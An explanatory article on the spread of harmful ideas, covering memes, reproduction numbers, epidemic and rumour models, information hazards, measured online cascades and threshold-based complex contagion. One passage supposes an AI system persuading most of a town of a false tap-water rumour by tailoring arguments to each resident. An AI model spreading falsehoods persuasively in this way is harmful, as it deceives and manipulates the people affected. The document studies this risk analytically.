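# How harmful ideas spread: contagion models, information hazards and persuasive AI

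## Ideas that spread and the harm they can do

Beliefs, stories and habits spread from person to person through talk, writing and example, a process researchers call diffusion or social contagion. Epidemiologists, economists, sociologists and computer scientists have built models of it. Many of these models come from the study of infectious disease, where an outbreak's growth depends on how many new cases each case produces. Most of what people pass on is harmless or useful, but some of it does damage because it is false, because it is true and dangerous, or because it sets an example that others copy.

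The biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* for a unit of imitation, shortening the Greek-derived "mimeme" so that it would sound a little like "gene". His examples were tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. Most people now use the word for joke images on the internet, which are a small part of what he meant. Here a *meme* is any idea, story, phrase or practice that people copy from one mind to another.

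People seldom copy ideas exactly. Dawkins admitted to being on "shaky ground" here, since a scientist who hears an idea and repeats it will usually change it somewhat. He dealt with this by defining the meme as the core that everyone who holds the idea has in common. If some people believe A without B, and others B without A, then A and B are separate memes. Anyone who wants to count the people who believe a rumour therefore has to decide first which versions of it are the same rumour.

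### One rumour, step by step

Suppose an anonymous post on a town's community page falsely claims that the tap water is making people ill, and a thousand residents read it. Reading the post is *exposure*, which means encountering a message, whether or not one comes to believe it.

Nine hundred of them dismiss the post, but the other hundred believe it and start buying bottled water. *Adoption* means coming to believe an idea, or to act on it, after exposure. The definition includes action because people often act on things they only half believe. A father who thinks the post is probably nonsense but switches to bottled water for the baby anyway has adopted the rumour. The hundred are also *seeds*, people who got the idea from the original source and not from another adopter.

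One of the seeds, Maria, mentions the water to her sister and four colleagues over lunch. This is *retransmission*, passing an idea on after adopting it. The conversation exposes these five people to the story, and the steps begin again. If her sister believes it, Maria's adoption has caused hers, and the two adoptions start a *cascade*, a chain in which earlier adoptions cause later ones.

People drop out at every step. Some scroll past the post, some read it and disbelieve it, and some believe it but never bring it up. A message can succeed at one step and fail at the next. A well-sourced explanation of how the town treats its water might convince nearly everyone who reads it but give none of them a reason to repeat it.

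### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists summarise person-to-person spread with the *reproduction number*, or R. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) defines R, at its most basic, as the average number of secondary infections that one infected person causes. For ideas, R is the average number of new adopters that one adopter produces.

If the average adopter of the water rumour tells 5 people, and 10% of those people adopt it, then

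R = 5 × 0.10 = 0.5.

The hundred seeds produce about fifty new adopters, the fifty produce about twenty-five, and the rumour dies out after roughly a hundred adoptions beyond the seeds. With R above 1, each round is on average larger than the one before, at least until few people are left who haven't heard the rumour, though chance can still end a chain in its first few links. A cascade that keeps growing after its original source stops is called a *self-sustaining cascade*, and it requires R above 1. If a moderator deletes the original post, the rumour soon fades when R is 0.5, but when R is 1.5 the deletion probably comes too late because residents are already spreading the rumour to one another.

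Both numbers in the calculation depend on the town as much as on the rumour. Vegvari and colleagues point out that R for a disease also reflects the make-up of a population and how its members behave, as well as the pathogen. Early estimates of R for the virus that causes COVID-19 ranged from 2.0 to 6.5 in different countries. The water rumour would spread further in a town where parents talk at the school gate than in one where they drive off at once, and less far where people trust the water company. An R for an idea therefore needs to be given with a population and a date.

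R also depends on who is counted. *IPSR Model* (2025), a mathematical treatment of misinformation, defines R as the number of new *spreaders* that one spreader creates when everybody else is still susceptible. Its threshold is also 1. This count leaves out the resident who believes the story, buys the bottled water and tells nobody. Under the definition used here, she counts as somebody's new adopter, but she lowers the average because she produces none of her own. Counting adopters is better for judging harm, since people who believe a story without spreading it can act on it as readily as those who spread it.

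### Large audiences without a cascade

The seeds of the water rumour all got it from the same post. This is *common-source spread*, in which many people adopt an idea from one source, such as a broadcast, without needing to pass it on.

Investigators of disease outbreaks have to work out early whether cases come from a shared source or spread from person to person, because the right response depends on it. The CDC, the US public health agency, teaches the distinction in an online lesson with graphs of new cases by date. When diners fall ill after a single meal, cases rise quickly to a peak and then tail off. When the source persists, the curve climbs slowly and may level out, as it did in the American salmonella outbreak of 2008–2009, in which people went on eating contaminated peanut butter for months. Measles passes from person to person, and in the textbook case its curve has a series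 of progressively taller peaks, one incubation period apart. Real outbreaks rarely fit these shapes exactly, according to the lesson. Taking contaminated peanut butter off the shelves removes the cause of new cases, but measles has no shared source to remove.

It is harder to judge how contagious an idea is than how contagious an infection is, and the number of people who believe the idea is a poor guide. If the post about the water had reached a hundred thousand readers and convinced the same share of them, ten thousand people would now believe it, but R would still be 0.5. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, point out that the Super Bowl draws more than 100 million viewers without any viewer having to recruit another. The speed of spread is also a poor guide. Researchers used to read an S-shaped adoption curve (rapid growth, then saturation)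 as evidence of social contagion, but marketing and mass media can produce the same curve.

A record of who got the idea from whom settles the matter. Goel and colleagues assembled one for about a billion introductions of web links on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012, covering news stories, videos, images and petitions. If any account a person followed had posted the link before they did, the researchers took the most recent such account as the source. Otherwise, they treated the person as the start of a new tree. The average tree held 1.3 posts, so ten introductions led to three further posts on average. Each poster therefore produced about 0.23 new posters (three divided by thirteen).

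That figure is a rough proxy for R and could be too high or too low. Someone who posts a link to mock it counts as an adopter. Someone who found the link on television is counted as having copied a friend if the friend posted it first, while someone who got it from a friend by email is counted as having found it independently. An average over a billion mostly forgettable links can also hide a rare one that spread much better.

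Goel and colleagues therefore looked separately at the trees that reached at least a hundred posts, about one in 4,000. They measured the average distance between pairs of posters in each tree. This distance is about 2 when everyone copies a single account, and it grows when posts are passed along through longer chains of accounts. For images and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the median was under 3, so even the most popular ones were mostly broadcasts by accounts with huge followings. For petitions, the median was between 7 and 8, which corresponds to three or four generations of branching. Long chains do occur, but they can't be recognised from their growth curves alone. In a sample that Goel and colleagues drew, the curve of the most broadcast-like tree had almost the same shape as that of the most chain-like one.

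Recommendation algorithms make it even harder to distinguish contagion from common-source spread. If a platform shows the water post to more residents *because* Maria and her neighbours reacted to it, their adoptions helped cause the later ones, which therefore count towards R. If the platform would have promoted the post anyway, the spread is common-source. An outsider who sees only the view count cannot tell which kind of spread occurred.

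### Three routes to harm

**False belief that leads to bad action.** In the spring of 2020, methanol, a toxic alcohol, poisoned more than 6,150 people in Iran, and by 20 May the reported deaths had reached 804. *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning* (Heidari and Sayfouri, 2021) names the illusion that alcohol could eliminate the coronavirus as a major cause. That belief hurt the people who held it, but false beliefs can also hurt others. Between 30 July and 7 August 2024, anti-immigration demonstrations and riots broke out across the UK, and some crowds targeted mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee partly attributes the demonstrations and riots to false claims on social media about the killing of three children in Southport. Neither account distinguishes between people who got the falsehood from a widely read source and those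 who heard it from a friend, so neither can be used to estimate a reproduction number (R).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *information hazards* for risks that arise from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, if a locksmith discovers that a cheap magnet opens a popular make of front door lock and publishes the trick, burglars can use it. True information can also cause harm without a criminal. A correct report that a bank is short of cash may lead depositors to withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail when it might otherwise have survived the month. Fact-checking doesn't prevent these harms because the information is accurate.

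**An example that others imitate.** A practice can spread without anyone asserting anything. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites patients waiting for a transplant who turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so, and they inferred that the organs were bad. The survey also mentions surgical fads and quack treatments that doctors took up by relying on what their colleagues were doing. Many newspapers leave the method out of a report of a suicide for fear of imitation. A report that included the method would be true, so this route overlaps with the previous one, but the danger comes from the example as well as from any instructions.

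How much R matters depends on the route by which an idea does harm. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) warn in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that R0 does not measure how severe a disease is, and the same caution applies to ideas. The water rumour costs each believer only the price of a few bottles of water, however fast it spreads. The belief about alcohol could kill a person who never repeated it. A single burglar can use the lock trick, so people who own that lock are at risk even if R is close to zero, whereas a bank run takes a crowd of depositors. A low R limits how many people an idea reaches beyond its seeds, but not what any one of them does.

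### Several meanings of "cascade"

Writers on this subject use the word "cascade" for processes that have little in common. In economics, Bikhchandani and colleagues define an *information cascade* as a situation in which people do best to choose an action regardless of their own private evidence. For example, someone who has watched two others accept an offer may reasonably accept it too, even though her own information counts against it. The next person then learns nothing from her choice about what she knew, so a whole line of sensible people can settle on the wrong action.

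In computer science, the same phrase refers to a record of how an item spread. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) defines an information cascade as the set of people who helped spread an item, each with the time they did so. Any post that people share has such a record, including one that ten thousand fans all copied directly from the same celebrity, and the people in it need not have ignored any evidence.

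In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an *availability cascade*, in which a view seems more plausible because people keep hearing it in public. Some of those who repeat it believe it because others seem to. Others adjust what they say to stay socially acceptable, so public agreement can greatly exceed private belief.

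From here on, "cascade" on its own means only the kind of chain seen in the water rumour, in which earlier adoptions cause later ones. "Information cascade" keeps its meaning from economics. One adoption following another is not enough to make a cascade, because two neighbours who start buying bottled water a day apart may both be reacting to the post rather than one to the other.

### Spread that outlasts its source

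In another version of this example, an AI system replaces the anonymous post. It talks to each of the thousand residents, answers their doubts and adjusts its case to what they care about. It convinces nine hundred of them, where the post convinced a hundred. That success rate is invented, but experiments have found that conversations with AI systems can change people's minds.

The town has nine times as many seeds, but R may not have changed. It depends on what the nine hundred people later tell others in their own words, without the AI system. If each of them still tells five people and convinces one in ten, R is 0.5 and the belief starts to die out as soon as the system stops promoting it. A source that never stopped could do great harm without any cascade, by reaching everyone directly. That would be common-source spread, and switching off the source would stop new adoptions from it.

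For an idea to keep spreading without its source, the people the source persuaded would also have to become more inclined to raise the subject, or learn an argument that still works when an amateur repeats it from memory. The central question is whether a highly persuasive source, particularly an AI system, could cause this and so push R above 1 among people it has never spoken to.

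## Epidemic models of rumours and ideas

The water rumour's hundred seeds led to about two hundred adopters, including the seeds themselves. That doubling follows from a general rule in the simplest model of spread, the *branching process*. In this model, each adopter independently produces a random number of new adopters, R on average, and never runs out of people to tell.

Let T be the expected number of adopters that one seed leads to, counting the seed. The seed produces R new adopters on average, and each of them starts a chain with the same expected total. So T = 1 + R × T, and for R below 1

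T = 1/(1 − R).

| R | Expected adopters per seed, seed included | Expected adopters from 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100,000 |

The total climbs steeply as R nears 1. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an adopter per seed, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds ninety. Someone who can measure R only to the nearest tenth therefore can't forecast how many people will adopt an idea near the threshold. R can also be calculated from the total, because it equals the share of adopters who got the idea from another adopter. For links on Twitter, trees averaged 1.3 posts, which gave the figure of 0.23.

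Above 1 the expected total has no limit, yet many chains still die young. Suppose the number of people each adopter convinces follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent events. With R at 1.5, 22% of seeds convince nobody, and others convince one or two people who convince nobody in turn. A chain dies out only if the chains of all the seed's recruits die out, so the probability q of extinction satisfies

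q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

If the number of people each adopter recruits follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, a chain started by one person has a 42% chance of dying out when R is 1.5 and a 20% chance when R is 2. Luck matters more when a few people do most of the spreading. If one adopter in ten recruits fifteen people and the other nine recruit none, R is still 1.5, but about 94% of chains die out. Luck matters very little for a source that starts many chains. With Poisson recruitment and an R of 1.5, ten chains would all die out about once in 6,000 attempts.

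### Running out of susceptible people

A branching process assumes that the supply of new listeners never runs out, so *A Stochastic ISCS Markov Model for Fake News Propagation* (2026) uses one only for the first phase of a false story, when almost nobody has heard it. In that phase R = N × p, where N is the number of contacts and p is the probability of spreading the story at each. This is the same calculation as for the water rumour, with its five listeners and 10% probability. To follow an idea beyond the first phase, a model has to track how many people have yet to hear it.

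The standard way to do that dates from 1927, when Kermack and McKendrick divided a population into susceptible, infected and removed people (the *SIR model*). Goffman and Newill (1964), in *Generalization of Epidemic Theory*, applied it to the transmission of ideas, treating bursts of scientific research as "intellectual epidemics". *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) gives the equations for the number of susceptibles S and infectives I:

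dS/dt = −βSI − δS + μ

dI/dt = βSI − γI + ν

The term βSI is the number of new adoptions per unit of time. It increases with the number of susceptibles (S) and infectives (I) because adoption requires a meeting between the two. Infectives stop spreading the idea at rate γ and susceptibles drop out without adopting it at rate δ, and both then join the removed group. New susceptibles, such as students entering a field, arrive at rate μ, and people who already hold the idea arrive at rate ν.

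An infective stays active for an average time of 1/γ and makes βS converts per unit of time, so each makes R = βS/γ converts on average. If no infectives arrive from outside, their number grows only while S exceeds γ/β, that is, while R is above 1. Growth uses up susceptibles until R falls to 1, and then the number of infectives declines. Outside arrivals, at rate ν, lower the threshold to (γ − ν/I)/β, so the number of infectives can rise even though each makes fewer than one convert on average. These arrivals act as a common source, and while they continue, a growing number of believers doesn't prove that R is above 1.

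If nobody enters or leaves the population, the share s of people whom the idea never reaches satisfies s = e^(−R(1 − s)), where R is the initial value. This has the same form as the extinction equation. Frozen Evolution's *The spreading of memes is governed by the same laws* rearranges it to R = ln(1/s)/(1 − s), which could be used to calculate a meme's R from the share of people it missed. An idea with an R of 1.1 reaches 18% of the population, one with 1.5 reaches 58%, and one with 3 reaches 94%. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) criticises the SIR model for implying near-universal exposure whenever R exceeds 1, which is unrealistic for misinformation. The criticism is fair for large R, but in the model an idea with an R of 1.1 still misses about four people in five.

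### Rumours that go stale

In the SIR model, people recover at a rate that doesn't depend on whom they meet, but people spreading a rumour often stop because the person they are telling already knows it. Replying to Goffman and Newill in *Epidemics and Rumours*, Daley and Kendall (1964) warned that even the qualitative results of a rumour model need not match those of an epidemic model.

The Daley-Kendall model divides people into *ignorants*, *spreaders* and *stiflers*, who know the rumour but have stopped telling it. When a spreader meets an ignorant, the ignorant becomes a spreader. When a spreader meets a stifler, the spreader becomes a stifler, and when two spreaders meet, both become stiflers. Maki and Thompson later simplified the last rule so that only the spreader who started the conversation becomes a stifler. *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor* (2020) points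 out that the two versions follow the same equations in a large population.

Both versions leave about 20% of people who never hear the rumour. Duan and Ganesh (2020), in *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour*, prove this for the Maki-Thompson model, and the core of the argument is bookkeeping. Take a town of n people, and let y be the share who still haven't heard when the last spreader stops. The other n(1 − y) people each heard the rumour in one successful telling, and each of them stopped after one failed telling. The town has therefore seen about 2n(1 − y) tellings. Every telling picks a resident at random, so it misses any particular resident with probability 1 − 1/n, and all of them miss her with probability close to e^(−2(1 − y)). That probability is also the share who never hear:

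y = e^(−2(1 − y)), so y ≈ 0.203.

This is the SIR result for an R of 2, although the rumour model does not take R as an input. The 2 arises because each spreader averages one successful attempt to pass on the rumour and stops after one failure. If spreaders instead stop after k failures, the 2 becomes k + 1, and the share who never hear the rumour falls to 6% for two failures and 2% for three.

The model has no threshold. When a share x of the town is still ignorant, a spreader makes x/(1 − x) converts on average before her first failure. That is 999 converts when one person in a thousand has heard the rumour, and 1 when half have. At that halfway point, the share of the town spreading the rumour peaks at 31%. *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models* (2025) calculates this peak for versions in which telling and stopping are probabilistic. If people talk less often,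 the rumour takes longer to spread but still reaches the same 80% of the town, because early spreaders meet hardly anyone who has already heard it.

Even widespread disbelief doesn't create a threshold. If only one telling in ten convinces an ignorant, and the unconvinced stay open to persuasion, the 2 in the equation becomes 1.1 and the rumour still convinces 18% of the town.

All this assumes that spreaders never simply get bored. If they also stop at some constant rate, regardless of whom they meet, a slow enough rumour dies out at the start and there is a threshold again. *Epidemic Modelling* (1999), a textbook, also warns that how spreaders stop can change conclusions about thresholds. People presumably stop both because of whom they meet and because they get bored, so an R above 1 is still a sensible requirement for a self-sustaining cascade.

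### Content that passes only between like minds

The models so far treat everyone as equally easy to convince. *An “opinion reproduction number” for infodemics in a bounded-confidence content-spreading process* (Brooks and Porter, 2025) instead gives each person in a network an opinion between 0 and 1, and gives the content a fixed opinion. Someone who receives the content from a contact adopts its opinion and shares it only if the two opinions differ by less than a set distance c, a rule called *bounded confidence*.

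The *opinion reproduction number*, R, is the expected number of contacts who go on to share the content. If opinions are spread evenly over the scale, a contact is receptive to content in the middle of the scale with probability 2c. In a random network where the number of contacts per person follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, R = 2cλ. With an average of five contacts and a c of 0.2, R is 2. For the same values, content at the end of the scale has an R of 1, which is exactly the threshold, because receptive people are on only one side of it.

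In simulations with 10,000 people, c = 0.05 (R = 0.5) and five seeds, Brooks and Porter got about ten shares in total, matching the predicted 5/(1 − 0.5). They also found that the longest chains occur not far above the threshold. In networks of 2,000 people with c = 0.2, chains were longest at about four contacts per person (R = 1.6). With more contacts, the chains got shorter while the total rose to about 800, the 40% of people who were receptive. A long chain of adoptions is therefore a poor sign of how contagious something is.

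Brooks and Porter assign opinions across the network at random, but real friends tend to agree with each other. In a group whose members are all near the same end of the opinion scale, every contact is receptive, so extreme content that only just reaches the threshold in the general population could have an R of 5. It would spread rapidly through the group but mostly not beyond it.

### Measured values

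The most thorough attempt to measure R for an idea concerns a harmless one, the Feynman diagram, which physicists draw to organise long calculations about particles. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2016), in *The power of a good idea*, searched the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union page by page and counted the authors who used the diagrams in the first six to eight years. They fitted several epidemic models to the counts.

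The average estimate of R for the United States was about 7 in an SIR model, 23 in a model with an incubation period for learning the technique, and 15 in a model that also had sceptics competing for recruits. The same models gave 17, 105 and 65 for Japan. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute these high values to the many years over which a physicist can keep using and teaching the diagrams, rather than to especially frequent conversions. An idea with an R of 15 over a career can therefore spread more slowly than one with an R of 2 over a week.

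However, six years of data can't show how long people go on spreading an idea. The fitting procedure allowed this time to average up to 40 years, and in two of the three models the best fit for the United States was exactly 40. A lower limit would probably have produced a lower R. The ranking is more reliable than the R values, since Japan came first in every model. We can also be fairly confident that R was above 1, because historical records show that practically every early adopter had dealt repeatedly with other adopters before using the diagrams.

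The sceptics in the third model had real counterparts, such as the physicist Lev Landau, who blocked discussion of the diagrams in his Moscow seminar. In the model's equations, when a susceptible person adopts a rival view, the effect is the same as vaccination.

R has been much lower in marketing campaigns. Watts and Peretti (2007), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, report on campaigns that used software to record who forwarded a message to whom. A petition for gun control had an R of 0.58, an appeal for hurricane relief 0.77 and a laundry detergent promotion 0.041. No campaign that used the software consistently had an R above 1. Watts and Peretti nevertheless recommend the method, because companies, unlike viruses, can pay to start with a huge number of people. The detergent campaign started with over 900,000 people and gained another 40,000 from forwarding.

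A longer version of the article by Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016) breaks the campaigns down by generation and shows a rise in recruitment that the averages hide. The detergent's seeds recruited 0.036 people each, but the people they recruited brought in 0.14 each, and the next two generations about 0.2. For the petition, the figure rose from 0.47 among the seeds to 0.65 and then 0.69. Someone who hears from a friend may care more than someone on a mailing list, or may simply belong to a circle where people forward things. The seeds' R was a poor guide to the R of later generations, which determines whether a cascade can continue without more seeds.

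One of seven advertisements that an agency placed on the Huffington Post, a news site, came closer to the threshold than any of the other campaigns, with an R of 0.97. It had 4,073 paid views and 144,161 in total. The other six ranged from 0.51 to 0.75. Watts and colleagues credit the extra views to free publicity as well as sharing, so 0.97 is probably too high. Goel's earlier work on seven online settings, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Viral Marketing a Myth?*, found about two further adopters for every ten that conventional marketing produced, which gives an R of 0.17.

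Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020), in *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, found that R, the number of users who start posting about COVID-19 because of one user who already does, was above 1 on every platform they studied. They collected about 1.3 million posts and 7.5 million comments from 1 January to 14 February 2020, and estimated R with both an SIR model and a model that only describes the shape of the growth curve.

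| Platform | R, growth-curve model | R, SIR model |
|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1.42–1.52 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Reddit | 1.44–1.51 | 2.4–2.8 |
| YouTube | 1.56–1.70 | 3.2–3.5 |
| Twitter | 1.65–2.06 | 4.0–5.1 |
| Instagram | 2.02–2.64 | 110–160 |

Cinelli and colleagues call their own last figure unrealistic. It comes from a sudden jump in new users that no smooth epidemic curve can fit. The other figures have a more basic problem, which is that they mix contagion with the effect of news that reached many people at once. Activity on all five platforms changed around 20 January, the day of the World Health Organization's first situation report, and in those weeks people around the world were following the same news. The models count everyone whom the news prompted to post as infected by earlier users. They also track a topic rather than a belief, so a doctor correcting a rumour counts as a case. *Covid-19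 infodemic reveals new tipping point epidemiology and a revised R formula* (2020) adds that COVID-19 activity in online communities had several peaks, whereas a standard epidemic has one.

More recent work has the same difficulty because it still fits R to observed data. *Integrating Persuasion Theory* estimates the spreading and stopping rates, and therefore R, from daily counts of misinformation. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) runs an epidemic model on retweet networks and chooses R so that the model reproduces how fast certain accounts gained followers. It assumes that factual content and misinformation have the same R, so it can't show whether falsehoods are more contagious.

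The online estimates of R thus differ by method. When researchers traced who passed an item to whom, they found an average R below 1. The values above 1 come from rising totals, which outside news could also have produced. The traced figures deserve more weight, but an average below 1 does not rule out a rare item with an R above 1.

### Limited attention and repeated exposure

In *Information is not a Virus, and Other Consequences of Human Cognitive Limits*, Lerman (2016) argues that the disease analogy itself is flawed. Much of the evidence comes from Digg, a site where users voted for news stories and could see what the people they followed had voted for. In *What Stops Social Epidemics?*, Ver Steeg, Ghosh and Lerman (2011) followed 3,553 stories that reached Digg's front page in June 2009. Users with one friend who had voted for a story voted for it too 1.3% of the time. In a standard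 epidemic model on a network shaped like Digg's, a rate of only about 0.6% would be enough for a large outbreak. Yet most cascades reached fewer than 0.1% of active users, and the largest, on Michael Jackson's death, reached about 5%.

The standard model overestimates the effect of repeated exposure. It assumes that each infected friend gives a person an independent chance of infection, so ten friends at 1.3% each would give a 12% chance of voting. The real figure was roughly a tenth of that. Repeated exposure was common because Digg users clustered together. About 63% of those who saw a story through friends had more than one friend voting for it. When Ver Steeg and colleagues ran a simulation in which people who ignored a story once never voted for it later, the outbreaks shrank about tenfold, to roughly their real size.

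Lerman traces the weak response to limited attention. In an experiment, people who saw a list of 100 items gave those at the top three to five times as much attention as those lower down. A message soon moves out of view in the long feeds of users who follow many accounts, so the best-connected people, who would matter most in an epidemic, are the least likely to pass it on. When researchers separated Twitter users by how many accounts they follow, the chance of retweeting rose with each further exposure. It seemed to fall only in the combined data, because nearly everyone with many exposures has a long feed. Lerman concludes that, after allowing for what people see, online sharing behaves like simple contagion, in which a single contact can be enough.

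That conclusion improves the analogy more than it undermines it. People still pass things on with some probability per contact, but many of those contacts are with messages they never notice. R can still be defined as the number of new adopters per adopter. But it can't be estimated by multiplying a person's number of followers by a fixed chance of adoption, as in the calculation for the water rumour, because one spreader's followers often follow the next spreader too. A Digg story could quickly win hundreds of votes and then stall inside its cluster, so an R measured in its first hours would have been far too high for later ones.

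Lerman is too quick to dismiss a simpler explanation, that most items have an R below 1 from the start. She argues that so much shared information can hardly all be uninteresting, but people can find a link interesting and still have no reason to pass it on.

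## Ideas that need several contacts to spread

Sharing a link is quick and free, so one contact is often enough to prompt it. Few people would join a strike or refuse a vaccine because a single acquaintance had done so. They wait until several others have, either because acting alone is risky or because an odd claim sounds less odd when a third friend repeats it. When adoption needs reinforcement from several contacts, the spread is called *complex contagion*. It violates the epidemic models' assumption that each contact has its own independent chance of success.

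### Thresholds in a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a *threshold*, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to rumours, since some people believe a story the first time they hear it and others only after hearing it from several people.

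Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, and the riot would end with one person. Newspapers would report a mob in the first case and a lone vandal in the second, even though the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51.

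The same reasoning works for any crowd. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share rioting after t steps. At the next step everyone whose threshold is r(t) or lower is rioting, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter tried this with bell-shaped distributions of thresholds that averaged 25 in a crowd of 100. When the standard deviation was just under 12.2, the riot stalled at about six people. Just above that value, nearly everyone joined, because a few more people with very low thresholds carried the riot to the many with thresholds near 25.

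Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose crowds of 100 gather at random in a city where thresholds run evenly from 0% to 99%. Granovetter calculated that about half would produce one rioter or none, because they happen to include nobody with a threshold of 0% or nobody with a threshold of 1%.

Such fragility depends on people obeying their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the strict rule with a probability of acting,

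p = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is a person's threshold, L is the percentage already acting, and a larger m means stricter obedience. With m at 0.2, a person with threshold 2 has a 45% chance of joining a lone rioter at each step, so the gap in the second crowd hardly matters. Macy and Evtushenko found that most of the unpredictability vanished, and that a crowd with no instigator could start by accident. The one-person knife edge is therefore mostly an artefact of exact thresholds. They still agree with Granovetter that a crowd can get stuck far from what its members want on average.

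### Why very sparse and very dense networks block cascades

People usually see only what their own contacts do. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) therefore placed people in a random network where each person adopts an idea once a fraction φ of their contacts have adopted it. Watts calls people *vulnerable* if a single adopting contact is enough to make them adopt, which is the case when they have no more than 1/φ contacts. If φ is 0.18, people with five or fewer contacts are vulnerable.

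A single seed can set off a cascade through a large share of the network if

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z,

where pₖ is the share of people with k contacts, ρₖ is the probability that such a person is vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts. Dividing both sides by z turns this into the familiar condition that R is above 1. A random link from an adopter leads to a person with k contacts with probability k pₖ/z, because people with more contacts sit at the end of more links. That person adopts with probability ρₖ and then has k − 1 other contacts to influence.

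With φ at 0.18, R is 0.5 when people average half a contact each, 1.9 at three contacts, 0.9 at six and 0.1 at ten. Almost everyone in a very sparse network is easy to convince, but they have hardly anyone to tell. In a very dense network, people have plenty of others to tell, but a single adopter is too small a share of anyone's contacts to convince them. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that more contacts help a disease pass its threshold for spreading but can push a threshold cascade below its own.

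Cascades are rarest and largest when a network is almost too densely connected for them to happen. In a simulation of 1,000 people with about six contacts each, Watts started 1,000 cascades, each from a single person. Nearly all of them died out immediately, but one spread through the whole network. Once the vulnerable people have all adopted, everyone else has several contacts who have adopted, and adopts too. A community could therefore reject hundreds of rumours and then believe one that is no more convincing than the rest.

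R can therefore rise during a threshold cascade, whereas in a simple epidemic it falls as susceptible people run out. Watts's condition can also miss some cascades, because it counts only people who would follow a single adopter. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) describes large cascades in finite networks where the condition rules them out. Two adopters in one vulnerable group may share a more resistant contact, who adopts the idea after both of them have and carries it into another group.

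### Two standard algorithms

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) describes two of the algorithms that computer scientists most often use to simulate spread. Both start with a set of active people and run in steps until nobody new becomes active.

In the *independent cascade* algorithm, a person v who has just become active gets only one chance to activate each inactive contact w. The attempt succeeds with probability p(v,w), regardless of what has happened before, and if it succeeds, w becomes active at the next step. This is simple contagion, and amounts to a branching process on a network.

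In the *linear threshold* model, each contact w of a person v has a weight b(v,w) in v's decision, and the weights for v add up to at most 1. Each person has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1 before the process starts. At each step, v becomes active if the weights of v's active contacts add up to at least v's threshold.

Despite its name, the second algorithm doesn't require reinforcement. If someone has four equally weighted contacts, the chance that they have adopted is 25% after one contact adopts, 50% after two and 75% after three, so the first contact adds as much as any later one. With a fixed threshold of three contacts, the chances would be 0%, 0% and 100%.

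The difference matters to anyone choosing whom to recruit first. Kempe and colleagues proved that picking seeds one at a time, always taking the person who adds most to the expected total, gets at least about 63% of the best achievable spread under both algorithms. This works because each further seed adds less than it would have added earlier. When everyone has a fixed threshold, however, the first seed may achieve nothing and the third may win over a whole group. They showed that no efficient method can then guarantee anything close to the best result, on the standard assumption that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution (P ≠ NP).

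### Long ties and tight clusters

A *long tie* joins people whose other friends don't know one another, such as a villager and a cousin in the capital. Long ties speed up the spread of diseases and news by bringing them to places they haven't yet reached. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that long ties can slow the spread of complex contagions.

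Suppose people stand in a ring, each of them friends with the two nearest people on either side, and nobody adopts an idea until two friends have. If two neighbours adopt it, they convince the people next to them, and the idea spreads around the ring in both directions. If a friendship across the ring replaces one of these local friendships, the person at its far end hears from only one adopter and doesn't adopt the idea. The idea also stalls at the gap left by the lost friendship, because the next people in line each have one adopting friend instead of two. If there is a second gap elsewhere, the idea never reaches the people in between.

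Complex contagion needs a *wide bridge*, meaning several ties between the same two groups. *Complex Contagions*, a summary by Centola's research group, gives high-risk social movements and unproven technologies as examples of complex contagion. It suggests that movements may so often spread from one neighbourhood to the next because they need wide bridges.

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested the argument on 1,528 people from health websites, each of whom got six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Each of the six trials compared two networks of equal size, with between 98 and 144 people in each network and the same number of buddies for everyone in the trial. In the clustered network, a person's buddies shared buddies with one another, while the random network removed those overlaps. The spread in each network started from one seed,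 and whenever someone registered for a health forum, their buddies received an email inviting them to join.

After three weeks, an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38% in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second email made people significantly more likely to register, and a third increased the likelihood by a smaller amount. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

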